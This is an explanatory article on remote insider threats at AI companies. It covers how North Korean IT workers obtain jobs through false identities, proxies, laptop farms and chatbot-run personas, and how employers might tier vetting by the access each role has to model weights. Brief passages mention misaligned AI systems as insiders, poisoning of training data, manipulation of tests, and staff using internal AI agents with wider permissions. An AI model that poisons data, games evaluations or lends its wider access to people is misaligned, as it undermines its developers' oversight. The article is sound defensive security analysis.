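# Remote insiders at AI companies and how to vet job candidates

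## How people get remote jobs under false identities

An insider is someone who harms an organisation, deliberately or through carelessness, by using the access it gave them to its systems, premises or information. Remote work lets more people become insiders, because a company can advertise a programming job, interview applicants by video, post a laptop to the one it chooses and pay a salary for years without any of its staff meeting the employee in person. Some people exploit this to get jobs under false identities, while others apply honestly and later steal from their employer or sabotage it.

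AI companies face both problems. Their staff can access source code, unreleased models and model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid to train it.

### Kinds of insider

The official American definitions of an insider are broader than everyday usage. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum on AI systems as insiders, collects them. The National Insider Threat Task Force, a US government body, wrote in 2012 of insiders who use their authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly" to do harm, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also counts carelessness and mistakes. On this reading, somebody is an insider if the organisation granted them access and their actions then cause damage, whether or not they meant to cause it.

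A hiring process is much more effective against some kinds of insider than others. An impostor hire holds the job under a stolen, borrowed or invented identity. Someone sent or recruited by a foreign state may apply under their real name, with a real degree and references. An employee may join in good faith and turn against the company years later, perhaps over a grievance. Another may expose a secret through carelessness.

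Vetting, the checks an employer makes before and around hiring, works best against impostors, because they have to lie about who they are while the employer is checking. The employer can test the claimed identity against documents, records, and the candidate's face and location. The same tests would have done little about Robert Hanssen, the senior FBI official who passed counterintelligence to an adversary state and hid it for decades, or Terry Childs, the engineer who denied San Francisco control over parts of its own computer network. Both men used their real identities, and Pistillo and colleagues list both among their past cases. It is less clear how well vetting works against a state's agent who uses a real name. A background check (a search of criminal, employment and education records under the name a candidate gives) would have no false name to expose, though it might turn up a worrying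 affiliation.

The categories overlap. The best-documented impostors are also sent by a state, and some of them collect a salary at first and later steal data.

### From identity to payment

In the North Korean IT worker scheme, the state places North Korean programmers in remote jobs abroad under false identities. UN sanctions have cut off much of the country's foreign income, and the salaries help to pay for its nuclear and missile programmes. Gerut (2025), in the Fortune article *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded 220% over the past 12 months*, described how the state trains young men in technology at elite schools around Pyongyang and sends them in teams of four or five to countries including China, Russia, Nigeria, Cambodia and the United Arab Emirates. A defector said the quota was $10,000 a month for each worker.

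People other than North Korean IT workers also lie to get remote jobs. Conant and Tilley (2025), threat researchers at the identity software company Okta, point out in *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* that people who secretly hold several remote jobs at once share some of the North Korean workers' behaviors and motives. But governments have studied the North Korean scheme more closely than any other kind of employment fraud. A good official description of it is the *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which several governments issued jointly on 31 July 2026.

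The worker first forges identity documents or impersonates a real person, often using images of documents supplied by a facilitator. A facilitator is a third party who lends an impostor hire an identity, an address, a bank account or a face. According to Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market*, some of the borrowed identities belong to dead US citizens. In ITPro's *Amazon CSO Stephen Schmidt says the company has rejected more than 1,800* (2025), Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, says operatives have become more careful about whom they impersonate. They used to prefer people with little online presence, but now impersonate real software engineers with credible records. He says they also take over dormant LinkedIn accounts or pay the owners for access.

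The workers have also begun to invent employers. In June 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that they used American front companies to get remote technology jobs. In August it reported that they had created fake companies with AI-generated websites, GitHub accounts and email, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. An employer who writes to a candidate's previous company for a reference could therefore be writing to the people running the scheme.

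People using false identities apply for jobs in bulk through freelance marketplaces, LinkedIn and staffing agencies. *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat*, by the security vendor Flare, describes internal timesheets on which North Korean workers log their applications, and slide decks with advice on landing a job. Sam Rubin of the security firm Palo Alto Networks told Axios that a large client posted a vacancy and within twelve hours had a pile of applications, more than 90% of which appeared to come from North Koreans. This was a single vacancy, and Rubin presumably mentioned it because it was extreme.

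The person in the interview may not be the person who will do the work. Trevor Hilligoss of SpyCloud Labs, another security firm, told Axios that the workers have a hierarchy in which the best English speakers do the interviews and then hand the job to a developer. Some interviewees also use AI to answer questions or alter their appearance, though the evidence for altered appearance is weaker than headlines suggest. CrowdStrike (2025) wrote that the workers "reportedly" use real-time deepfakes, meaning video, images or sound that AI has generated or altered to show a person who is not there. According to Gerut, the firm's investigators directly saw workers search for face-swapping applications and pay for subscriptions to deepfake services. The payments strongly suggest that the workers used these services, but do not prove it.

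The operatives do not always need software. Digi24, a Romanian news outlet citing the Financial Times, reported in March 2026 that many companies had tightened their online interviews and that the North Koreans had responded by paying real people to attend in their place. In the governments' July alert, IC3 warns that workers increasingly use proxies in interviews and that the proxies may even "establish in-person contact to create a false sense of trust". Meeting a candidate in person therefore does not prove that the same person will do the job.

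After making an offer, the employer sends the new hire a laptop. The new hire asks for it to go to a different address, often citing a last-minute move or a family emergency. That address is a laptop farm, where a facilitator keeps company laptops running so that people elsewhere can operate them. On the employer's network, the laptop appears to be where the employee claims to live. Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona, and a US court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Gerut that American prosecutions had made such farms more expensive to run in the United States and that new ones were appearing in Europe.

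Somebody then does the work, sometimes very well, so a manager who looks for poor performance as a sign of fraud may not see it for a long time. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, told Axios that one employer, on hearing that a staff member was probably North Korean, replied, "You guys better be right, because that is my best guy." A team may share one job, and IC3 notes that the person on the other end can change with the time of day. Chatbots also help a single worker keep up the correspondence for several jobs.

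Workers also need facilitators to get paid. They often avoid direct deposit and ask for a money transfer service or cryptocurrency instead. In many cases they give the employer the bank account of a third party, who forwards the money abroad and keeps part of it as a fee. The US Treasury announced sanctions against one set of intermediaries in March 2026 in *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* (DPRK abbreviates North Korea's official name). One of them, the head of a Vietnamese company, had converted about $2.5 million, including IT workers' earnings, into cryptocurrency for North Koreans over two years. The North Korean government reportedly keeps most of what the workers earn.

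Many placements seem to go no further than this. In others, the worker copies sensitive data or brings malware into the employer's network, and the employer later receives a demand for money. Conant and Tilley link the reports of theft and extortion to employers who unknowingly hired such workers and then moved to dismiss them. Axios describes the extortion as a last attempt to get something out of a job that is ending. Dismissing such a worker is therefore risky in itself.

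### PurpleDelta, one operation from the inside

Official warnings describe the stages in general terms. *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, shows one group going through them. PurpleDelta is the company's name for North Korean IT workers. Its researchers used recordings of the operators' screens, along with their spreadsheets and chat messages, so their account is closer to direct observation than most sources on the subject.

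The operators probably worked from China, many of them with ties to the city of Shenyang. The evidence that they were North Korean is circumstantial, but some of it is good. One password fragment looked random but spells "my mother" when typed on a Korean keyboard. Some operators looked up the current time in Pyongyang.

Together, the operators used at least 22 invented personas, who claimed to live in the United States (especially Florida), Germany or Brazil. The personas had AI-generated photographs and identity documents from an illicit supplier. Each had its own browser profile and calendar. The operators used shared spreadsheets to track which persona had applied for which job, since several sometimes applied for the same one. In some cases they sent at least 60 applications a day. Between late 2024 and early 2025 they approached more than 1,100 companies, about 80% of them in North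 America. At 60 applications a day, applying once to each of 1,100 companies takes less than three weeks, so each rejection makes almost no difference to the operation.

The operators set up a separate ChatGPT assistant for many of the personas, with instructions to answer in character and keep the backstory consistent. During on-camera interviews, they transcribed the questions, pasted them into the chatbot and read out its replies, sometimes word for word and sometimes even when the answers were wrong. Recorded Future interprets their willingness to appear on camera as an adaptation. In September 2024, a British sanctions office still listed refusal to turn on video as a possible warning sign, and by January 2025 the FBI was warning about face-swapping in video interviews.

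The researchers judged it "highly likely" that the operators held jobs at ten or more organisations, in AI, financial technology, IT services, media and the non-profit sector. Ten employers out of 1,100 companies would mean that about one in a hundred hired an operator. This ratio is crude, because ten is a minimum and Recorded Future attributes the 1,100 companies to a single cluster of operators in one passage and to several clusters in another.

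In the recordings, a manager praises an operator's code but complains about his last-minute absence. Operators missed meetings in their existing jobs because they gave priority to interviews for new ones. During one team call, a helper messages the operator on Telegram about a birthday and an absence, and asks him to find an easy task in the meantime. The helper was evidently doing work for him. At least two facilitators looked after company laptops. When one reported that the employer had locked a machine, the operator told him to try reinstalling the operating system so that they could sell the laptop.

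Alexander Leslie of Recorded Future remarked in ITPro's *The scale of PurpleDelta's operation is easy to miss* that a company that receives a single application cannot see the wider operation. It sees one candidate with a plausible CV. The signs of fraud show up mostly when applications are compared, which a hiring manager who has only one of them cannot do.

### How large the scheme is

Several figures circulate, and they count different things.

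Conant and Tilley tracked more than 130 identities, belonging to workers and facilitators, and linked them to over 6,500 initial job interviews at more than 5,000 companies up to mid-2025, or about 50 interviews per identity. People who quote the 5,000 as the number of infiltrated companies misread it, because it counts companies that held interviews. Conant and Tilley estimate, with less confidence, that at most 10% of the candidates reached a follow-up interview. About half the organisations were outside the technology sector, and 27% were outside the United States. They believe their sample is a small part of the whole. They withhold much of their method to avoid revealing how they watched the workers, so nobody outside can check the count, although they say that law enforcement, industry peers and affected companies have validated it.

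CrowdStrike found that the workers had entered over 320 companies in twelve months, up 220% from the year before, which implies an earlier figure of about 100. Axios describes the 320 as incidents that CrowdStrike investigated, and one company can have several incidents. An earlier CrowdStrike tally gave 304 incidents in a year for the whole North Korean group. About 120 of these (40%) were insider operations, which roughly agrees with the implied figure of 100. It is unclear how much of the rise is real, because CrowdStrike learns about cases through its own investigations and monitoring, and more employers will have known what to look for after a year of public warnings.

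Schmidt said in December 2025 that Amazon had stopped more than 1,800 attempts to get work there since April 2024 by people it suspected were North Korean. He said such applications had risen by an average of 27% from quarter to quarter during 2025, which would multiply them by about 2.6 over a full year. HR Grapevine's *Amazon warns HR as job applications from North Korean imposters surge* (2025) specifies that the 1,800 includes attempts to get in through contractors. PurpleDelta's operators each used several personas, so the attempts Amazon counted probably came from far fewer people.

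The US Treasury put the revenue of the North Korean IT worker scheme at nearly $800 million in 2024 but gave no method. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a range of $350 million to $800 million a year as of 2024, which puts the Treasury's number at the top. Gerut cites a UN estimate of $250 million to $600 million for the years since 2018.

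Eleven nations jointly track breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea through the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Its October 2025 report, *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions*, provides a separate account that can serve as a rough check.

38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) cites the MSMT's estimate that a worker typically earns between $3,500 and $10,000 a month. At the top of that range, about 6,700 workers would bring in the Treasury's figure of $800 million a year. At the bottom, it would take about 19,000. According to Flare, a UN panel estimated in 2023 that there were 3,000 to 10,000 of these workers. The Treasury's figure is therefore possible, but it requires a workforce near the top of the UN's range or many of the high earners who, according to a 2022 US advisory, can earn more than $300,000 a year.

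Okta, CrowdStrike, Recorded Future, Flare and most of the experts whom journalists quote sell products against the problem they are measuring. This is a reason to be cautious about their growth rates, and more so about how they describe the threat. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the scheme is large, since governments that sell no such products describe the same conduct and courts have convicted people for it. Companies also have reasons to underreport the problem. Nine security officials told Axios that they had yet to meet a Fortune 500 company that had not hired a North Korean IT worker by mistake, yet few companies will discuss it. They fear embarrassment and legal consequences, because the US Treasury can impose civil penalties for sanctions breaches even if the employer did not know about them. Officials say they prefer cooperation to prosecutions, but a cautious lawyer may still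 advise silence.

### AI companies as targets

Since mid-2023, Conant and Tilley have seen a "marked increase" in interviews at organisations that focus on AI, both pure AI companies and businesses that build AI into existing products. They do not conclude that North Korea has singled out the sector. AI companies have been hiring many engineers quickly, and people who apply for every remote engineering job will apply for more AI jobs when more are advertised. Rushed hiring can also make screening less rigorous.

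Schmidt has seen a similar pattern at Amazon. KnowBe4's *Amazon Warns of Fraudulent North Korean Job Applicants* (2025) quotes him saying that the operatives are "increasingly targeting AI and machine learning roles", and he gives the same mundane explanation, that these jobs are in higher demand. Amazon also found one impostor already working there as a systems development contractor. According to ITPro, the security team noticed that the worker's keystrokes arrived with a lag of more than 110 milliseconds, too long for somebody typing in the United States.

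The PurpleDelta recordings contain the closest thing to a documented case at an AI company. One operator kept the email and Slack accounts of "Patrick", who had a job at an AI company, open on his screen while he interviewed as "Michael Brown" at a company that makes physical therapy technology. Recorded Future does not name the AI company or describe what Patrick could access there. Google, which builds frontier models (the most capable ones of their time), told reporters in May 2025 that it had seen North Korean applicants, but Axios mentions no hire. None of these accounts identifies a frontier AI company that has employed an impostor, but that is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because so many employers keep such cases quiet.

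### Wages and espionage

Money is the usual motive. Conant and Tilley call wages the primary objective, and Axios found the operations "predominantly focused on making money". An operator who skips meetings at an AI company to interview for a job in physical therapy does not seem to be there to spy.

Employers fear espionage more, but the public evidence for it is patchier. Recorded Future saw operators record internal meetings and wrote that it "cannot rule out" that they were passing proprietary data or source code to the state. ITPro reported that they had been doing so, which goes beyond the study. The US Treasury says more firmly that workers have planted malware to extract proprietary and sensitive information, but only "in certain instances". Michael Barnhart of the security firm DTEX told Axios that workers have stolen intellectual property and then worked on the projects themselves,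 and that his teams see them studying AI, drones and defence contracts. The fear about AI is that North Korea might build its own models with data from American companies, which Axios presents as a possibility.

Sources disagree about how closely the two motives are connected. The monitoring team treats the IT workers as part of North Korea's wider hacking apparatus, while 38 North objects that this conflates a business that earns salaries with units whose task is theft. 38 North gives the example of Munchables, a cryptocurrency game. In 2024, people who were probably IT workers exploited its code and took about $62.5 million. They then struggled to move the money and showed little skill at laundering it, as one would expect of software developers who had seen an opportunity more than of a professional hacking unit. The example also lends the monitoring team some support, because IT workers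 probably did commit the theft, and the team links them to other cryptocurrency thefts as well.

The incentives also favour more of this. North Korean hackers stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024, according to the monitoring team's count in WorldECR's *North Korea stole $2.84b in crypto over 21 months* (2025). That is more than the highest estimate of what the IT workers earned that year. If employers get better at refusing impostors and income from salaries falls, the remaining workers' access becomes relatively more valuable. Conant and Tilley expect units that specialise in espionage and ransomware to take an interest in that access, and already see early signs of this.

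When an AI company is hiring, the difference between a worker who wants only a salary and a spy matters less than it might seem. The worker would have the same login as a spy in the same job, and he answers to a state that can change his instructions. The employer has no good way to find out his motive in advance, but it does decide which systems the job gives him access to.

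## Deciding how strictly to vet each role

Before advertising a job, an employer can work out how much harm someone in that job could do. It can then check the few applicants for high-risk jobs very thoroughly and the rest lightly.

### What an AI company could lose

Model weights are the obvious target because a thief who copies them gets the finished model. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the developer also loses control over the model's safeguards. Whoever holds the copy can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, or use it for their own AI research. Weights are files, which helps the defender because a company can list the servers that hold them and the accounts that can read those servers.

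Training methods are harder to secure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research institute RAND, reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given standard about every eight months. At that rate, stealing a year's worth of methods is like nearly tripling one's computing power. Yet a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give a method away. The specialists RAND consulted rated obtaining this knowledge through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from the weakest to the strongest.

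Companies also use their newest models internally before anyone outside sees them. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, about six weeks before the company announced it. Some employees work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the filters that make public models refuse harmful requests. An insider with such a version can ask it for help with a cyberattack without having to steal anything.

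Before releasing a model, companies test whether it could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or break into computer systems. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, warns that such a test could release export-controlled information to whoever runs it. A thief could also learn from the results where the model's safeguards are weak.

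Finally, a company can lose the integrity of its training code and data if somebody tampers with them. Delaney and colleagues describe insiders who poison training data, corrupt the training code or manipulate the tests. They warn that the damage could build up from one generation of models to the next and be hard to detect. A saboteur needs permission to make changes but doesn't need to copy anything out, so alarms for large outgoing transfers would not catch him.

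Different jobs give access to different assets. Engineers who run the training clusters can often reach both the weights and the code. Researchers and executives know the methods. Evaluation staff see unreleased models and the results of the weapons tests. Anyone who writes or rates training data, including low-paid contractors, can affect a model's integrity. Seniority is a poor guide to what a person can reach or affect. A junior engineer who maintains storage servers may be able to copy the weights when the head of marketing cannot.

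### Grading the job before the person

Governments faced this problem long before AI companies did, and they grade the position before they look at the applicant. Under the *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), American agencies rate positions with a tool called the Position Designation System. An official uses it to review a job's duties and estimate how much damage the holder could do through misconduct. The rating determines how deeply investigators look into whoever takes the job.

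Secrecy classifications follow the same principle. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, defines each level by the harm disclosure would do to national security: damage for "Confidential" information, serious damage for "Secret" and exceptionally grave damage for "Top Secret". A clearance alone doesn't give someone access to particular information, because they must also need it for their work.

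According to Government Digital and Data's *The vetting process*, Britain's baseline vetting covers identity, employment history, the right to work and criminal record, and more sensitive roles may need additional vetting.

An AI company can copy this arrangement by sorting its jobs into access tiers, which are groups of roles whose holders could do similar damage and therefore receive the same vetting. The background check can be deeper for some tiers than others, but the identity check should be nearly the same for all of them, because every other check is a search under the name the candidate gives. If the candidate is using someone else's name, any clean record the search finds is that person's. An impostor who is hired into a low tier can also apply for an internal transfer to a higher one.

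### Three steps for foreign staff

Just Security sets out a version of this for AI companies in three steps, according to what an employee can reach.

Most staff would need only status and list screening, in which the employer establishes their citizenship or immigration status and checks their names against official lists of restricted people and organisations.

The employer would also review the foreign contacts of employees who query unreleased models or run weapons-related or hacking tests. Just Security takes the criteria from an American arms-export rule, under which the employer looks for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, or business and financial ties. Nationality alone does not bar anyone under the rule.

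The few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face scrutiny modelled on SEAD-4, the guidelines US officials use to decide who may hold a security clearance. Just Security lists foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability among the factors to weigh. The company would collect the information with a detailed questionnaire and keep checking after the person started work.

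The proposal covers foreign employees because it grew out of export-control law, so an employer who followed it exactly would miss two kinds of insider. North Korean impostors often claim to be Americans, and an employer deceived by a stolen American identity would not review the impostor's foreign contacts. The employer would also miss citizens who work for another state, as Robert Hanssen did while at the FBI. A company can reduce both gaps by first verifying everyone's identity and then applying the steps to everyone in a role, including citizens, as far as employment law lets it ask the questions.

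### What a clearance adds to a commercial check

Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), from 2017, contains criteria for judging a file, so it is useful only to somebody who has one. Most of the work in a clearance goes into assembling the file.

Walsh and colleagues describe the clearance process, which starts when an agency makes a conditional offer and sponsors the applicant, since nobody can apply for a clearance on their own. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire and, for many positions, gives fingerprints, which officials use to verify identity and search criminal records. The agency then runs its first database checks, covering credit, citizenship and federal law-enforcement records, and may grant interim access based on the results. An investigator collects records and, where the clearance level requires it, interviews the applicant, references and other contacts. A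 trained adjudicator then weighs the findings against the SEAD-4 guidelines. Agencies can also require a polygraph or a psychological examination. One agency may refuse a risk that another accepts.

The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five to ten years. It now runs automated checks throughout their service, covering such things as foreign travel, suspicious financial activity and criminal records. Private employers have the same reason to keep checking, because the risk a person poses can change after they are vetted. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach about AI systems as insiders, counts vetting among the measures an employer takes before deciding to trust somebody, and describes insider risk as evolving, sometimes rapidly.

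An ordinary company check is much less thorough than this. In their agenda *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment. Such a check will not reveal that a candidate has debts that make him easy to blackmail, is in touch with a foreign intelligence service, or could be pressured in some other way. Gekker and colleagues propose that the government either extend clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles or run parts of the clearance process on them, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance.

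The description of what commercial checks leave out is convincing, but the examples support the proposed remedy unevenly. In the North Korean scheme, the employer was mistaken about the applicant's identity. Fingerprints might well expose such an applicant, but a deeper look at the finances of the person whose name he used would not. The other example is a former Google engineer whom an American court convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. He is closer to the kind of insider a clearance investigation looks for, though nobody can say whether one would have found anything when he was hired. Delaney and colleagues concede that even world-class personnel security cannot remove the risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch.

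The experts behind the agenda seem to have seen enhanced background checks more as good value than as the most urgent task. Gekker and colleagues drew on more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. The checks ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness and were not in the top ten for importance.

A private employer can copy the questionnaire, the interviews and the SEAD-4 criteria, but it doesn't have access to federal databases and can't rely on the legal penalties that can follow a false statement to the government. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, may narrow this gap. According to Just Security, it directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies, and it lists help with personnel vetting among the forms of assistance. How much help the companies will get is still unclear.

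### RAND's security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which became the industry's common vocabulary. Each level is defined by the attacker it should withstand. According to *Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, SL1 stops amateurs, SL3 deals with criminal syndicates or insiders, and SL5 is for a company that a state has made its priority target. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a company could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three, while SL5 would take at least five years and need help from national security agencies.

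One of the 2024 report's personnel priorities was to reduce the number of people who can reach the sensitive systems. As a rough calculation, suppose that one employee in a thousand would steal the weights given the chance, and that the employer cannot tell which one. If 1,000 people have access, the probability that at least one of them would steal the weights is about 63%. If 50 people have access, it is about 5%. To get the same improvement through vetting alone, the company would have to detect 19 out of every 20 would-be thieves among its applicants, and no known check is certain to do that.

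Requiring two people to approve every copy reduces the risk further, because two of the 50 would then have to be thieves. The probability of that is about 0.1%. The rate of one in a thousand is invented, and the 0.1% also assumes that thieves turn up independently of each other, which may not be true because a state that has placed one person can try to place a second.

In a July 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the levels to training methods. They expect the two lower levels to require little beyond established good practice. The third adds a formal programme against insider threats and stricter separation of information, so fewer people know a complete method. At the top two levels, a company could need vetting to government standards and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. The researchers do not claim that every company should go that far. Their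 levels describe what it would take to stop a given attacker, and a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its methods at the second.

### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, has made the most detailed attempt to turn the top level into rules. It published a preliminary draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, version 0.1, in March (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) and updated it in June (SL5 Task Force, 2026). The standard assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 skilled people who have years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion.

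Under the draft, a company gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. It reviews these levels every year and whenever a job's duties change significantly. Everybody fills in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the one for government clearances. For SenL-4 and SenL-5, the company also interviews the candidate and the references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

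Employees accept more obligations at higher levels. At SenL-1 and SenL-2, they accept confidentiality and monitoring. At SenL-3, they must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, which also makes it harder to work secretly for several companies. At SenL-4, they must give notice of travel, and at SenL-5, some restrictions continue after they leave the company.

Thiergart and colleagues add safeguards in case this vetting misses a spy. Two people must approve any operation on the weights, including at least one SenL-5 custodian. They justify this rule partly by the limits of private vetting against sophisticated adversaries. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. The protected network has no connection to the outside world, and every access point to it must be inside such a room. An employee could therefore work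 from a distant company office that met the building rules, but not from home.

The draft and the Just Security proposal differ most at the bottom of the scale. For most employees, Just Security's proposal would require little more than their status and a name search, while the draft requires SenL-1 employees to complete a comprehensive disclosure form. This is partly because the two are designed to stop different attackers. A state with $1 billion to spend could place somebody in a harmless job and wait for a promotion, so it makes some sense to collect the information at the start. A company that mainly fears fraud would spend a lot of effort on an intrusive questionnaire for every recruiter and accountant and learn little from it. The company would also create a file of employees' debts and foreign relatives that would be valuable to a hostile intelligence service.

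Much about the personnel rules remains unsettled. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact definitions of the levels to a separate document, and they list as an open question whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, which contains what appears to be a later wording of the rule, gives companies two options for the top levels. A company could enter a formal partnership with the government and rely on official investigators, which would give the strongest assurance but might require new law, or it could use the sensitivity levels on its own. The SL5 Task Force has also not yet decided what would count as equivalent screening for non-US citizens and for offices abroad.

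### What AI companies say about their own staff

There is little public information on this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders can see little of how developers safeguard their systems.

In a February 2026 risk report quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope" for ASL-3, a level of its own safety standard, because stopping them would take security investments beyond those it had made. Anthropic may have improved its defences since then, but the statement is still a reason not to assume that a leading AI company already vets its staff like an intelligence agency.

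OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer are listed as contributors to the SL5 standard. Their involvement shows that security leaders at both companies take the subject seriously, but not that either company has adopted the rules. According to the acknowledgements, being listed does not imply endorsement.

Just Security reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The restriction was based on nationality, not on any judgement about individuals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended the models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Just Security also cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier suggested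 barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

The speaker in the FAR.AI talk guessed that most frontier developers' overall security was between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. He said the companies do not state their levels publicly.

None of these accounts reveals which checks OpenAI, Anthropic or their competitors run for which jobs, how often they repeat them, how they divide projects between teams, or how many people can reach the weights. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since a list of checks would help somebody planning to evade them. Delaney and colleagues therefore suggest that companies give regulators the details in confidence, including the approximate number of employees and contractors at each level of access and the number who can use models with reduced filters. The law does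 not yet require companies to disclose much of this. California and New York require developers to describe how they manage the risks of using their models internally, but set no minimum for what the plan must contain. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice commit to protecting against insider threats.

### Six jobs sorted into tiers

The table sorts six jobs at an imaginary AI company into three tiers. It uses Just Security's steps but applies them to citizens and foreigners alike. Everyone gets the British-style baseline, a search of the restriction lists, and identity proofing, which means establishing that an identity exists and that the person presenting it is its owner.

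| Job | What the job can reach | Tier | Checks beyond the baseline | Fully remote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Staff records and candidates' files | 1 | None, but a second person approves hires into tier 3 | Yes |
| Website developer | Code of the public website | 1 | None, but a colleague reviews changes | Yes |
| Data labeller | Batches of text to rate | 1 | None, but several people rate a sample of the same items | Yes |
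| Evaluation researcher | Unreleased models and results of weapons-related tests | 2 | Review of foreign contacts and second jobs, repeated regularly | No, dangerous tests take place on site |
| Training-infrastructure engineer | Training code, clusters and saved copies of models | 3 | Questionnaire, interviews with references, finances and foreign ties, continuing checks | No |
| Engineer with weight access | The weights themselves | 3 | As for the infrastructure engineer, plus a second person for every operation on the weights | No |

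The recruiter is a more complicated case than the table suggests. A recruiter cannot copy a model but could let an impostor through, or tell a foreign intelligence service who has access to the weights and who has just been passed over for promotion. Limiting what one recruiter can do alone is easier and less clumsy than investigating every recruiter's bank account, which is why somebody else approves hires into the top tier.

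The data labeller's tier depends on how the company organises the work. A labeller who rates fixed batches of text can do a little damage to the training data, and comparing several people's ratings should expose most of it. A labeller who rates an unreleased model's answers during live conversations has the same access that puts the evaluation researcher in tier 2. Labelling is often contract work, so a company that does not want to vet hundreds of contractors that strictly should stop giving them access to the unreleased model.

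The evaluation researcher could also move from tier 2 to tier 3. Just Security puts anyone who can disable a model's safeguards in the most sensitive group, so a researcher who can retrain a model to remove its refusals belongs in tier 3. A researcher who can only send the model questions can stay in tier 2 and do much of the analysis at home.

A training-infrastructure engineer needs the same vetting as colleagues who work directly on the model weights, unless a technical barrier stops cluster administrators from reading those weights. Training software regularly saves copies of the unfinished weights, and an administrator can usually read whatever is on the cluster's disks. Without such a barrier, tier 2 vetting is too lenient for this engineer, even if the job is only to keep the machines running.

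The remote-work column is based on what the company would lose if it misjudged the person. Tier 3 staff can still write documents or attend meetings from home, but they should handle weights and training systems only on company premises, where colleagues can see who is at the keyboard. This restriction makes recruiting harder, so it is practical only if tier 3 stays small.

### When permissions outgrow the job description

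All of this assumes that people can do what their job descriptions say and nothing more. In practice, permissions tend to accumulate.

Suppose the company keeps its website and training files under one cloud account. During an outage, a colleague gives the website developer administrator rights to fix the problem, and nobody revokes them. He is still listed in tier 1, works from home, and has never been asked about his finances or foreign contacts, but he can now read the weights. If he is an impostor, the company has given access to its most valuable asset to someone it chose to vet only lightly. A job title such as "systems development contractor", which Amazon's impostor held, is little guide to what the holder can access.

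People also gain access in less obvious ways. An engineer moves to another team and keeps the old permissions. Five people use one person's account because they share the password. A company guards its newest model but leaves the weights of a retired one, which may still be highly capable, on an old server. Training methods leak through meetings and shared screens, where no system records who heard or saw them.

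A newer problem is that employees may gain extra access through the company's AI systems. Delaney and colleagues note that internal models often have access to training infrastructure, proprietary code and security controls. If a recruiter can instruct an AI agent that has wider permissions than she has, she effectively has the agent's permissions. According to Just Security, the company also needs to log what people ask its models and what the models answer, because an ordinary access log records who opened which file, but a model can produce sensitive information that was never in a file.

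A company should set each person's vetting tier by the most damaging thing that any account, password or AI agent under their control could do, regardless of their job title. To find out who needs the tier 3 checks, it should list every account and program that can read or change the model weights, trace each one to the people who control it, and compare their names with the list of staff who have passed those checks. Anyone who has access but has not passed must lose the permission or go through the vetting. Removing the permission is usually quicker, and most people will not miss it.

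The company then has to keep comparing the two lists, which software can do every night. The SL5 draft requires a review of each position every year and after significant changes, but a permission granted during an outage may not look like a change to the position. It could remain until the annual review, and Gekker and colleagues think a compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes.

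## Checking documents, work history and references

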